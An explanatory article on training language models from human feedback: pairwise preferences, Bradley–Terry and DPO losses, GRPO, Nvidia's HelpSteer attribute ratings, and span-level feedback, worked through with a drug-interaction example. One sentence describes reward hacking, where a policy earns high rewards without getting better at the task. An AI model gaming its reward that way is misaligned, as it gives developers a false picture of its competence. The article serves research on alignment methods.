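# Rubrics, attribute ratings and edits as alternatives to choosing between two strong answers

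## What does a choice between two good answers tell a model?

Companies that build chat assistants first train a language model to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives the model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but not a consistent habit of answering questions well. Developers then collect judgments of its answers from paid annotators or other language models, and adjust the model to produce more of what the judges liked. These judgments are usually pairwise preferences, in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one overall. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the standard reason pairwise preferences are popular: people find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score.

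What a model should learn from a choice between two answers is obvious when one is plainly wrong, but harder to tell when both are good. Suppose a 58-year-old woman has just started lisinopril, a tablet for high blood pressure, and asks whether she can keep taking ibuprofen for her knee.

Answer A is four paragraphs long. It explains that ibuprofen can blunt the effect of the tablet and strain the kidneys, that the risk rises with age, dehydration or a diuretic, that paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory gel is a common substitute, and that her doctor may want a blood test. It also says "An occasional ibuprofen is fine", which is true for most people but stated rather flatly. Answer B is four short sentences. It says that the two drugs can work against each other and harm the kidneys, and advises her to use paracetamol for now, ask a pharmacist before taking any more ibuprofen, and get help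 the same day if she is passing much less urine than usual.

Two answers to a prompt are both sound. A is more complete, and B is clearer and more cautious. If an annotator picks A, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, with A marked as the winner and B as the loser.

### From the choice to the training

Most methods turn that row into mathematics with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of someone preferring A depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's:

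$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen; a lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves these chances the same, so a reward is meaningful only relative to that of another answer to the same prompt.

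Nobody can observe $r$, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. This is typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. For each row of the dataset, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

If the reward model starts by giving A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 1.0, it puts the chance of A winning at 55%, and the loss is 0.60. Training widens the gap between the two rewards. If the gap reaches 1.2, the chance rises to 77% and the loss falls to 0.26. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy (the language model in training) towards answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

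Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any given reward, they note, there is a known formula for the policy that best trades reward against drift: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that formula for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

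$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a stronger push on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. At the start, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair gets the same weight, one half, whether the annotator found A far better or barely preferred it.

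A third method works on answers that the policy writes during training. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (*DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64), something scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average:

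$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four answers to the ibuprofen question with rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 would get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the above-average answer more likely and the below-average one less likely. But rewards of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 give the same four advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small and large spreads to the same size. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), when training on mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. GRPO can use scores from a reward model, a check against a known solution, or a rubric.

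A model judge can also replace the annotator. This is a language model that receives the prompt and both answers, often writes out a comparison, and ends with a verdict such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2". The verdict then enters the same formulas as a human choice. Judges differ in their biases. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a comparison on health questions, found that each extra unit of standardised length raised the odds of a higher score by a factor of 1.20 for the human evaluators and for GPT-5, but by 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. The paper also found that the models penalised surplus content less than missing content. A judge with these biases would lean towards the longer A whatever its merits, and the resulting row would look the same as the annotator's.

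### What the row leaves out

A choice between two good answers records which one the annotator preferred, but not why. The annotator may have picked A for the substitutes it lists, for the blood test, or because four paragraphs look thorough. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, clinicians compared two summaries of the same emergency patient, one by a model and one by a physician, and left comments giving reasons that their choices alone would not have shown. In one comment, a clinician preferred a summary because it contained no invented medical history, since "accuracy matters even if incomplete". In another, a clinician preferred a summary because it mentioned past drug-resistant bacteria in the urine, which bore on the patient's abdominal pain.

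Mixed reasons can also produce preferences that a single score per answer cannot represent. A third answer, C, might be even more cautious than B but badly organised. People might then prefer A to B for completeness, B to C for clarity, and C to A for caution. No set of single scores can reproduce that cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives such cycles as one way real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumptions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two more assumptions that often fail: that one scalar determines every preference, and that it doesn't matter which annotator judged.

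The row also doesn't mark any passage as better or worse. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments from which the model builds text. DPO therefore pushes toward all of A, including "An occasional ibuprofen is fine", and away from all of B, including the advice to ask a pharmacist. GRPO in its basic form doesn't distinguish between passages either, since every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that rewards each reasoning step separately, but it needs scores for the steps, which a choice between whole answers doesn't provide.

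A choice between two answers also doesn't show how much better the chosen one is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry, which infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, treats the two improvements as equally important. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, so they don't even show how often people would choose each answer.

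From this they prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because the choices don't show how large a gain on one prompt would make up for a loss on another. The theorem doesn't address how well choices rank two answers to the same prompt. To measure trade-offs across prompts, they asked labelers how much they would pay to move from the worse answer to the better, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Labelers reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This is encouraging, though a test on amounts of money rather favours the model trained on them.

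Finally, the row doesn't record what B did better. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians compared answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 with answers by other physicians on more than a thousand medical questions, along nine separate axes. The model's answers did better on eight, including agreement with medical consensus and fewer omissions, but worse on the ninth, the amount of inaccurate or irrelevant content. A single overall verdict would very likely have favored the model and left no record of that weakness.

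A reward model trained on many thousands of pairs can learn to favor complete answers even though no row mentions completeness, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. But if the complete answers in a dataset are also the long ones, the choices fit a preference for length equally well, and more rows of the same kind will not separate the two. Pukdee and colleagues show that, in principle, training with enough data and a flexible enough model recovers the probability of each choice if some set of scores can reproduce the annotators' choices. Otherwise, it produces the closest Bradley–Terry approximation. Even in the first case, the model predicts only which answer people will pick, and researchers have to guess the reasons from patterns across pairs.

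Close pairs also produce noisy labels. With the gap of 0.2 in the example above, the formula implies that about 45 annotators in 100 would have picked B. Developers could avoid this noise by collecting only pairs in which one answer is clearly better, but *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that such data may teach coarse habits of refusal or formatting and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

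### Asking for more than a choice

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also criticizes comparisons for omitting the degree of a preference and the reasons for it, and catalogues formats that record some of this information. The ibuprofen pair can illustrate the four formats that matter here.

Attribute ratings score each answer on named qualities, usually from one to five. Answer A might get 5 for completeness and 3 for clarity, and answer B the reverse, so the ratings still record that B was clearer even if A wins overall.

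In span feedback, the annotator marks particular passages, for example highlighting "An occasional ibuprofen is fine" as too sweeping and the list of substitutes as helpful. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected marks like these in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* because, they argue, one sampled answer is rarely better than another in every respect.

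An edit pair consists of an answer and its revision. A pharmacist changes the flat sentence to "Ask first, even about an occasional ibuprofen, if you have kidney disease or take a diuretic", and training treats the revised A as better than the original. Only that sentence differs, so the preference applies to that change.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for a single prompt. For example, the criteria might be that the answer explains the risk to the kidneys, offers a substitute, and tells the user to check before taking more. A language model judges the answer on each criterion separately, and the results add up to a reward.

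Whether any of these methods recovers the lost signal depends on which of at least three things researchers measure. The first is ordering, or whether a reward model or judge ranks the better answer first. Researchers usually test this on pairs with known winners, such as the 2,985 in RewardBench. The second is diagnosis, or whether the feedback shows what to change. A judge can prefer A every time without ever locating the sentence about occasional ibuprofen. The third is the quality of the policy after training, which has to be measured on fresh answers to new prompts.

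Success at ordering answers, diagnosing what to change or improving a policy does not guarantee success at the others. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators explain in writing why they preferred one answer, a simple form of diagnosis. A judge trained to produce those reasons before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained to output only the verdict scored 90.0. The reasons contained information about what to change but did not improve the ordering. Better ordering does not guarantee a better policy either. Pukdee and colleagues treat that as a separate question and point to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without getting better at the task.

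## Do ratings on several attributes say more than one overall judgment?

Between 2023 and 2025 the chip company Nvidia released a series of datasets that show how attribute ratings work in practice. In the first paper of the series, *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that preference data doesn't record what makes one answer more helpful than another, so a model trained on it can learn to favor long answers just because the better answers happened to be long. They had people score each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes instead. The guidelines for the second dataset define the ends of each scale roughly as follows.

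| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | misses the essence of what the user wanted | fits the spirit of the request completely |
| Correctness | gets everything wrong or ignores the task | accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | incomprehensible | clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | a child could follow it | an expert could have written it |
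| Verbosity | as short as it can be | long, with more detail than the prompt called for |

A higher score is better on the first three scales, but the last two describe style, and a 4 on either may be a fault. The definitions also overlap. Correctness includes completeness, and the guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so one of the five attributes is itself an overall judgment.

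Worked examples in the guidelines show annotators how to score each attribute separately. In response to a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema, an answer that blames the patient's tainted body and soul gets 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness, but 3 for coherence, because it is easy to follow. Another example uses a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for both correctness and helpfulness. A full sentence with the same content gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness.

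For the first HelpSteer dataset, about 200 annotators in the United States scored 37,120 answers, after training that ended with a test on 35 samples. One person scored each answer, without comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used 10,681 prompts, nearly all from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, with two answers to each. At least three people scored each answer, and each person scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other. The team found that this made the scores better calibrated, though it also means that the ratings involve some comparison. If the helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more annotators scored it. The team kept the three annotations that agreed best and threw out about half of the data it had collected.

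### From five scores to a reward model

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from the difference between two answers. A regression reward model learns to predict the scores that people gave to a single answer. It starts from a language model, which reads the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ and represents them as a long list of numbers at the answer's last token. One added layer turns that list into five predictions, $\hat{s}_1$ to $\hat{s}_5$, and training reduces their squared distance from the annotators' scores $s_1$ to $s_5$:

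$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

If the model predicts a helpfulness of 3.4 and the annotators gave 3, that attribute adds 0.16 to the sum. If they gave 2, it adds 1.96.

Regression on attribute ratings ties the predictions to a scale with a fixed meaning. Bradley–Terry rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that regression scores are comparable across prompts, so a predicted 4 on one prompt should mean a better answer than a predicted 2 on another. They also argue that a separate verbosity score helps the model distinguish length from quality.

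### Are these five judgments, or one judgment five times?

Five scores carry more information than one only if they can vary independently. The first two columns of numbers below show each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. The last column shows how closely HelpSteer2 annotators agreed on the final data, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower it most.

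| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

Correctness and helpfulness ratings share about 73% of their variance in HelpSteer and 89% in HelpSteer2, based on their squared correlations. An answer's correctness rating therefore largely predicts its helpfulness rating.

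The original HelpSteer data show an even stronger sign of overlap. Wang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts helpfulness from the other four attributes and found that together they explain 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity add only about a third of a percentage point.

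Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose between the two datasets because newer models nearly always write coherently, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so factual accuracy decides more of the overall verdict. That is plausible, but two other differences probably contributed. Helpfulness scores varied more in HelpSteer2, and each answer had several annotators instead of one, which reduces the random error that weakens a correlation.

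Ratings of different attributes can also rise and fall together because a rater's general impression affects all of them. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike looked at army officers' ratings of their men for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings rose and fell together far more than he thought the qualities themselves could. He concluded that an officer judged a man as good or inferior overall and let that judgment color each rating, which he called a halo.

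Annotators would produce a correlation like 0.943 whether or not liking an answer led them to raise all its ratings, because a wrong answer really is less helpful and the guidelines more or less make correctness a part of helpfulness. Thorndike had stronger evidence of this halo effect, because there is no strong reason for a clever soldier to have a fine physique.

Annotators' errors on correctness and helpfulness probably overlap, judging by the agreement figures. If single annotators agree at about 0.79, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92, by the standard Spearman–Brown formula. If each annotator's errors on correctness were unrelated to their errors on helpfulness, the two averages could not correlate above roughly 0.92, even if the attributes were identical. They correlate at 0.943, so someone who scores an answer too high on one attribute probably tends to score it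 too high on the other. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would missing a factual mistake, which inflates both scores. The calculation is rough, since the team had already filtered the annotations for agreement.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to add a factual error to a clear answer and see whether its coherence score drops, or have a different annotator score each attribute. In the HelpSteer datasets, each annotator scored all five attributes.

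The low correlations for complexity and verbosity don't rule out a halo effect either. Neither scale runs from bad to good, so an annotator who likes an answer has no reason to score it higher or lower. A correlation of 0.06 also doesn't prove that length is unimportant to people. If some annotators reward detail and others reward brevity, the two effects can cancel.

### The same people rate and compare

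After scoring both answers, the HelpSteer2 annotators also picked the better one, and Wang and colleagues published these choices as HelpSteer2-Preference. This allows an unusually clean comparison of ratings and choices, because the same annotators judged the same answers to the same prompts, and only the question they were asked differed.

Annotators chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), and wrote a justification. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. The guidelines rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in instruction following or correctness, so a slight preference in this dataset is meant to reflect presentation. If all else was equal, they were to prefer the shorter answer.

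The preference score closely followed the difference between the two helpfulness scores (correlation 0.902), which is not surprising when the same person has just given both. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparison separates answers more finely than a five-point scale does.

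Part of that 45.5% is probably due to chance. Three annotators choosing at random between the two "slightly better" options would all agree a quarter of the time, and the team made chance agreement more likely by keeping the three most similar choices out of as many as five. The result also concerns only helpfulness. Two equally helpful answers may differ in coherence or verbosity, and the guidelines tell annotators to base slight preferences on such differences. When the team had a language model sort the written justifications by topic, 30% discussed coherence and 24% discussed length. The result therefore shows that one overall score misses some real distinctions, but not that all five scores together would miss them.

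### What became of the close pairs

Annotators often disagreed about which answer was better and by how much. Agreement on the raw choices was only moderate, at 0.489. The team then averaged the three most similar choices for each pair, rounded the result, and removed the 10% of tasks in which even those three differed by more than two points, which raised agreement to 0.843. Excluding from training the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. These steps increase agreement almost by definition, since each one removes disagreement.

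The last step matters most for answers of similar quality. Suppose three annotators give −1, −1 and +1. The average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped from the training set even though two of the three preferred the first answer. A Bradley–Terry model could learn from that split, because it implies that the two rewards are close. Without such pairs, the model learns mainly from answers that people found easy to order and has to extrapolate to the rest. Dropping the pair also treats doubt and differences in taste as the same kind of noise. Annotators whose ratings average out to zero may each have been quite sure but had different tastes, and the guidelines themselves allow that a slight preference can be a matter of personal preference.

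Filtering out the high-disagreement tasks improved the reward model's score on RewardBench, which fell by a full point when the team put them back. But those tasks are not the near-ties, and RewardBench is poorly suited to detecting any harm from removing the near-ties, because every pair in it has a declared winner.

### The 2024 scores

Wang and colleagues trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the different kinds of feedback and tested them on RewardBench. The Chat-Hard column gives scores on the part of the benchmark that pairs great answers with good ones.

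| Training feedback | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings, helpfulness alone | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Choices, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Written justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Verdict alone | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by $m$, the strength of the preference from 1 to 3:

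$$-m\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. A "much better" pair thus counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs. This weighting recovers some of the information about how much better one answer is, which a bare choice leaves out. It raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7, about the same as with the ratings. The team concludes that the format of the feedback matters less than using all the information in it.

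A model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on choices scored 93.7, slightly better than models trained on either alone. When the team replaced the real choices with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, the score stayed at 92.9, so the real choices did add something that the ratings lacked. The gain was small, and the combined model's score fell to 93.3 after the team removed 42 training prompts that shared wording with the benchmark.

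The other four attributes did not improve the overall score, and if anything the five-attribute model did worse than helpfulness alone. Poor weighting is not the reason. To turn five predictions into one score, the team tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and kept the one that did best on RewardBench itself. If the other four attributes only lowered the score, the search could have set their weights to zero.

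On Chat-Hard the order reverses, with 85.5 for the five-attribute model and 84.2 for the helpfulness model. This is the comparison closest to the question of two good answers. The published percentages fit a subset of 456 pairs, of which the five-attribute model got 390 right and the helpfulness model 384. Because both models judged the same pairs, the significance of this six-pair lead depends on how many pairs only one of them got right. Under McNemar's test, the usual one for such comparisons, a lead of six is significant at the 5% level only if those pairs split six to zero. At seven to one the p-value is already 0.07, and two separately trained models almost certainly disagreed on far more than eight pairs. The weights were also chosen on the test itself, so the gap is no evidence for either side.

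The justifications gave disappointing results overall, mostly because of math and coding, where the model that wrote out reasons scored 84.9 and the one that gave only a verdict scored 90.9. On Chat-Hard, the model that wrote out reasons led by 82.2 to 80.0, a difference of ten pairs. Wang and colleagues caution that their annotators wrote free-form reasons for only about 6,600 tasks, and that more structured guidance might give a different result.

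They also compared the two kinds of feedback by using DPO to train one model on people's actual choices and another on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings. The model trained on actual choices scored higher on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge responses to mostly simple requests (40.4 to 32.6), and on Arena Hard, a set of 500 harder requests (52.8 to 47.7). The starting model had scored 38.1 and 55.7, so neither kind of feedback helped on the harder test. Still, for training on pairs, it seems better to ask people to choose between responses than to derive the choices from ratings.

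### After RewardBench

All of these scores are now out of date. A refined version of the combined model reached 94.1 and led more than 140 others on 1 October 2024, but by the following spring top models had passed 95%. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) judged the benchmark no longer relevant for the best reward models. The benchmark also gave away some of the better answers. In the math problems, for instance, good answers put the result in a box and bad ones put it after a heading. GPT-4 had also picked some of the winners in Chat-Hard, and this favored reward models that had learned from GPT-4's judgments.

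They moved to two harder tests. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. For its chat questions, RM-Bench takes a good answer from GPT-4o and inserts an error, sometimes by changing a single word. It then varies the length and formatting of both versions. The model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7 on RM-Bench, and only 48.0 on the hard part, where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. Random guessing would score 50. HelpSteer aimed to fix this confusion of length with quality. However, this model was trained on helpfulness ratings and choices, without the verbosity scores, so its results don't show whether those scores would have helped.

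HelpSteer3-Preference went back to the overall choice. Its 40,476 comparisons each come with a reason of one or two sentences but no attribute ratings. A companion dataset holds written feedback and edits on the same answers. The team wanted broader coverage because people were using models for harder work in more languages, while earlier public datasets were mostly in English and relied on generalists. So it recruited people with science degrees for the science questions, working software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part.

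One result from this release is decent evidence that the attribute ratings it left out would have been useful. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored just 54.8 on the coding part of JudgeBench, against 66.7 for a model trained on all the English data. The team explains that it had told annotators to weigh comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark scores only whether the program works. Each annotator's overall choice combined these criteria, so nobody could tell afterwards how much of it reflected correctness, which a separate correctness score would have recorded.

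The release also shows that a reward model can be better at ranking answers yet train a much worse policy. The model trained on the multilingual data scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, against 79.9 for the English one, largely because it misjudged long wrong answers less often. But when the team used each to train a policy, the policy trained with the English model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, against 69.8 for the other.

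### What the separate scores are good for

Even if five attributes rank answers no better than one, they are still worth collecting, most obviously because they let users steer a model's answers. In a method called SteerLM, developers use a regression model to label a large set of conversations with attribute scores. They then fine-tune a language model to write each answer given the prompt and those scores, so that a user can later ask for, say, high correctness and low verbosity. A model trained only on pairwise choices has no such settings. When Wang and colleagues raised the verbosity setting, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising complexity had a smaller effect, moving the reading level from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

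The attribute labels seem to help the policy too. With all of them, the SteerLM model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. Leaving out any one attribute lowered the score, and leaving out correctness lowered it most, to 6.92. These drops are the best evidence in the series that the attributes carry extra information, which is surprising because they are nearly redundant as predictors of helpfulness. However, this is one small test with one model as judge, and leaving out verbosity also made the answers shorter, which may have lowered the score by itself.

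The same experiment showed a trade-off that a single score would have hidden. Without the helpfulness labels, the MT-Bench score fell to 7.17, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 0.561 to 0.575. The difference is small, but it suggests that optimizing for helpfulness may slightly reduce accuracy.

Regression scores are also useful for filtering. A 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard every training answer that scores below 3. Bradley–Terry rewards can only rank answers to the same prompt. For example, the rewards of the model that scored 94.1 ranged from about −33 to 3, and an answer at −15 was as likely to have been chosen as rejected.

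### Putting the scores back together

Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so sooner or later someone has to weigh the attributes against each other. For HelpSteer2 the team searched for the weights that best separated good from bad answers on RewardBench prompts, and trained its policies on

$$\text{reward} = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence}.$$

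For the benchmark itself, it also used weights of +0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Suppose the long ibuprofen answer, A, gets 3, 4, 3, 2 and 4 on the five attributes in the order of the table, and the short one, B, gets 3, 3, 4, 1 and 1. The three-attribute reward is 6.50 for A and 6.15 for B. Adding the two style weights lowers A to 6.00 and raises B to 6.30, so B now wins on the same annotator scores.

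A weighted sum also lets a high rating on one attribute make up for a low rating on another. Under the formula above, losing one point of correctness lowers the score as much as losing 1.8 points of coherence, whether the answer is a poem or an explanation of a drug interaction. The formula also counts correctness twice, because helpfulness already includes it. These two attributes are so closely correlated that many different weightings rank answers in almost the same order, so the weights 0.65 and 0.8 don't measure what people value.

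Giving an attribute a large weight also doesn't guarantee that the model will improve on it. Correctness had the largest weight in that reward, yet reinforcement learning with the reward lowered the model's TruthfulQA score from 0.603 to 0.563. DPO on pairs chosen by helpfulness alone raised it to 0.632. Wang and colleagues suspect that their training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. Using helpfulness alone requires no weights, which they later gave as a practical reason to prefer it.

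Another option is to learn the weights from overall choices. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, did this for a benchmark of machine-written literature surveys in ten disciplines. A model scored each survey on several aspects, which gives a list of scores $\bar{x}_i$ for survey $i$, and another model picked the better survey in each pair. They then found the weights $w$, none of them negative, that best explained the choices:

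$$\max_{w \ge 0} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma\big(w^{\top}(\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_j)\big) - \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over pairs in which survey $i$ won, and the last term discourages extreme weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward built from visible parts, and it allowed physics and sociology to have different weights. But the overall choices now determine how much each part matters. If whoever makes those choices favors long answers, the parts that correlate with length will get larger weights.

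## What does marking the good and bad passages add?

Attribute ratings separate the qualities of an answer, but each rating applies to the whole answer. A correctness rating of 3 for the long ibuprofen answer doesn't show that the problem is in "An occasional ibuprofen is fine". Reinforcement learning has a version of this difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, because one reward for a long answer doesn't show which sentence led to it.

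With enough samples, overall scores will eventually be enough to identify bad sentences, because a bad sentence appears more often in low-scoring answers. But this is slow. Suppose an answer has ten sentences whose quality varies independently and by the same amount, and the score is the sum of their quality. For any one sentence, 90% of the variation in the score comes from the other nine. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) derives this kind of interference between segments mathematically for long-form writing.

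### A reward at the end of each passage

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, turned marks on passages into rewards for passages. In ordinary training the reward model's score goes to the last token of the answer, and every earlier token gets zero. Wu and colleagues cut the answer into segments and gave each segment's reward to that segment's last token. With $K$ reward models, one for each kind of error, the token at position $t$ receives

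$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends for reward model $k$, so the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. $R_k$ is the segment's reward and $w_k$ its weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, with $a_t$ the token and $s_t$ the text before it. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), credits each token with the rewards that come after it, counting near ones more than distant ones, so a sentence gets no credit or blame for what came before it.

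They illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first claims, wrongly, that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly explains that it boils at a lower temperature. The false sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. The true one gets +0.3 and +0.5, plus +0.3 because the answer is complete. A single preference reward for the whole answer might be −0.35, which would discourage the correct explanation along with the false claim.

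Each type of error has its own reward model, and each model scores a different length of text.

| Reward model | Text it scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | One sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 70.9% |
| Overall preference, for comparison | Whole answer | 57.2% |

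The first two models output +1 for "no error" or −1 for "error", and their accuracy is the share of segments they classify correctly. The last two output a score, and their accuracy is the share of pairs they order correctly.

Annotators can't highlight an omission, such as the blood test that the short ibuprofen answer never mentions. Instead, they marked the missing facts in the source material and wrote a corrected answer, from which Wu and colleagues derived pairs for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. One of the system's three rewards therefore still relies on comparing whole answers.

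### Marks against choices in 2023

The policy, T5-large, was tested on answering factual questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. It has fewer than a billion parameters and was first trained on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then marked one answer to each remaining question. For the preference version, the same workers compared four answers to each question in pairs. Marking and comparing each took about six minutes per question.

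On 200 test questions, people found fewer factual and relevance errors in answers from the model trained on marked passages. They judged its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Training on preferences also reduced factual errors, but made answers more irrelevant and repetitive than the starting model's.

The overall result was much closer. People preferred the policy trained on marks in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other policy in 24.5% (49), with the rest tied. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in four.

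The preference reward model was also a weak baseline, since it ordered only 57.2% of pairs correctly and guessing would get 50%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous than judgments of one kind of fault. That is probably part of the reason, but the completeness model's task was also easier, because an overlap calculation labelled its pairs rather than a person.

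As with attribute ratings, somebody has to decide how much weight each reward gets. When the team removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from about 102 to 179 tokens, as the policy copied long stretches of the source passages. When it removed the factual reward, the policy answered more directly and made more things up.

### Earlier rewards without any marks

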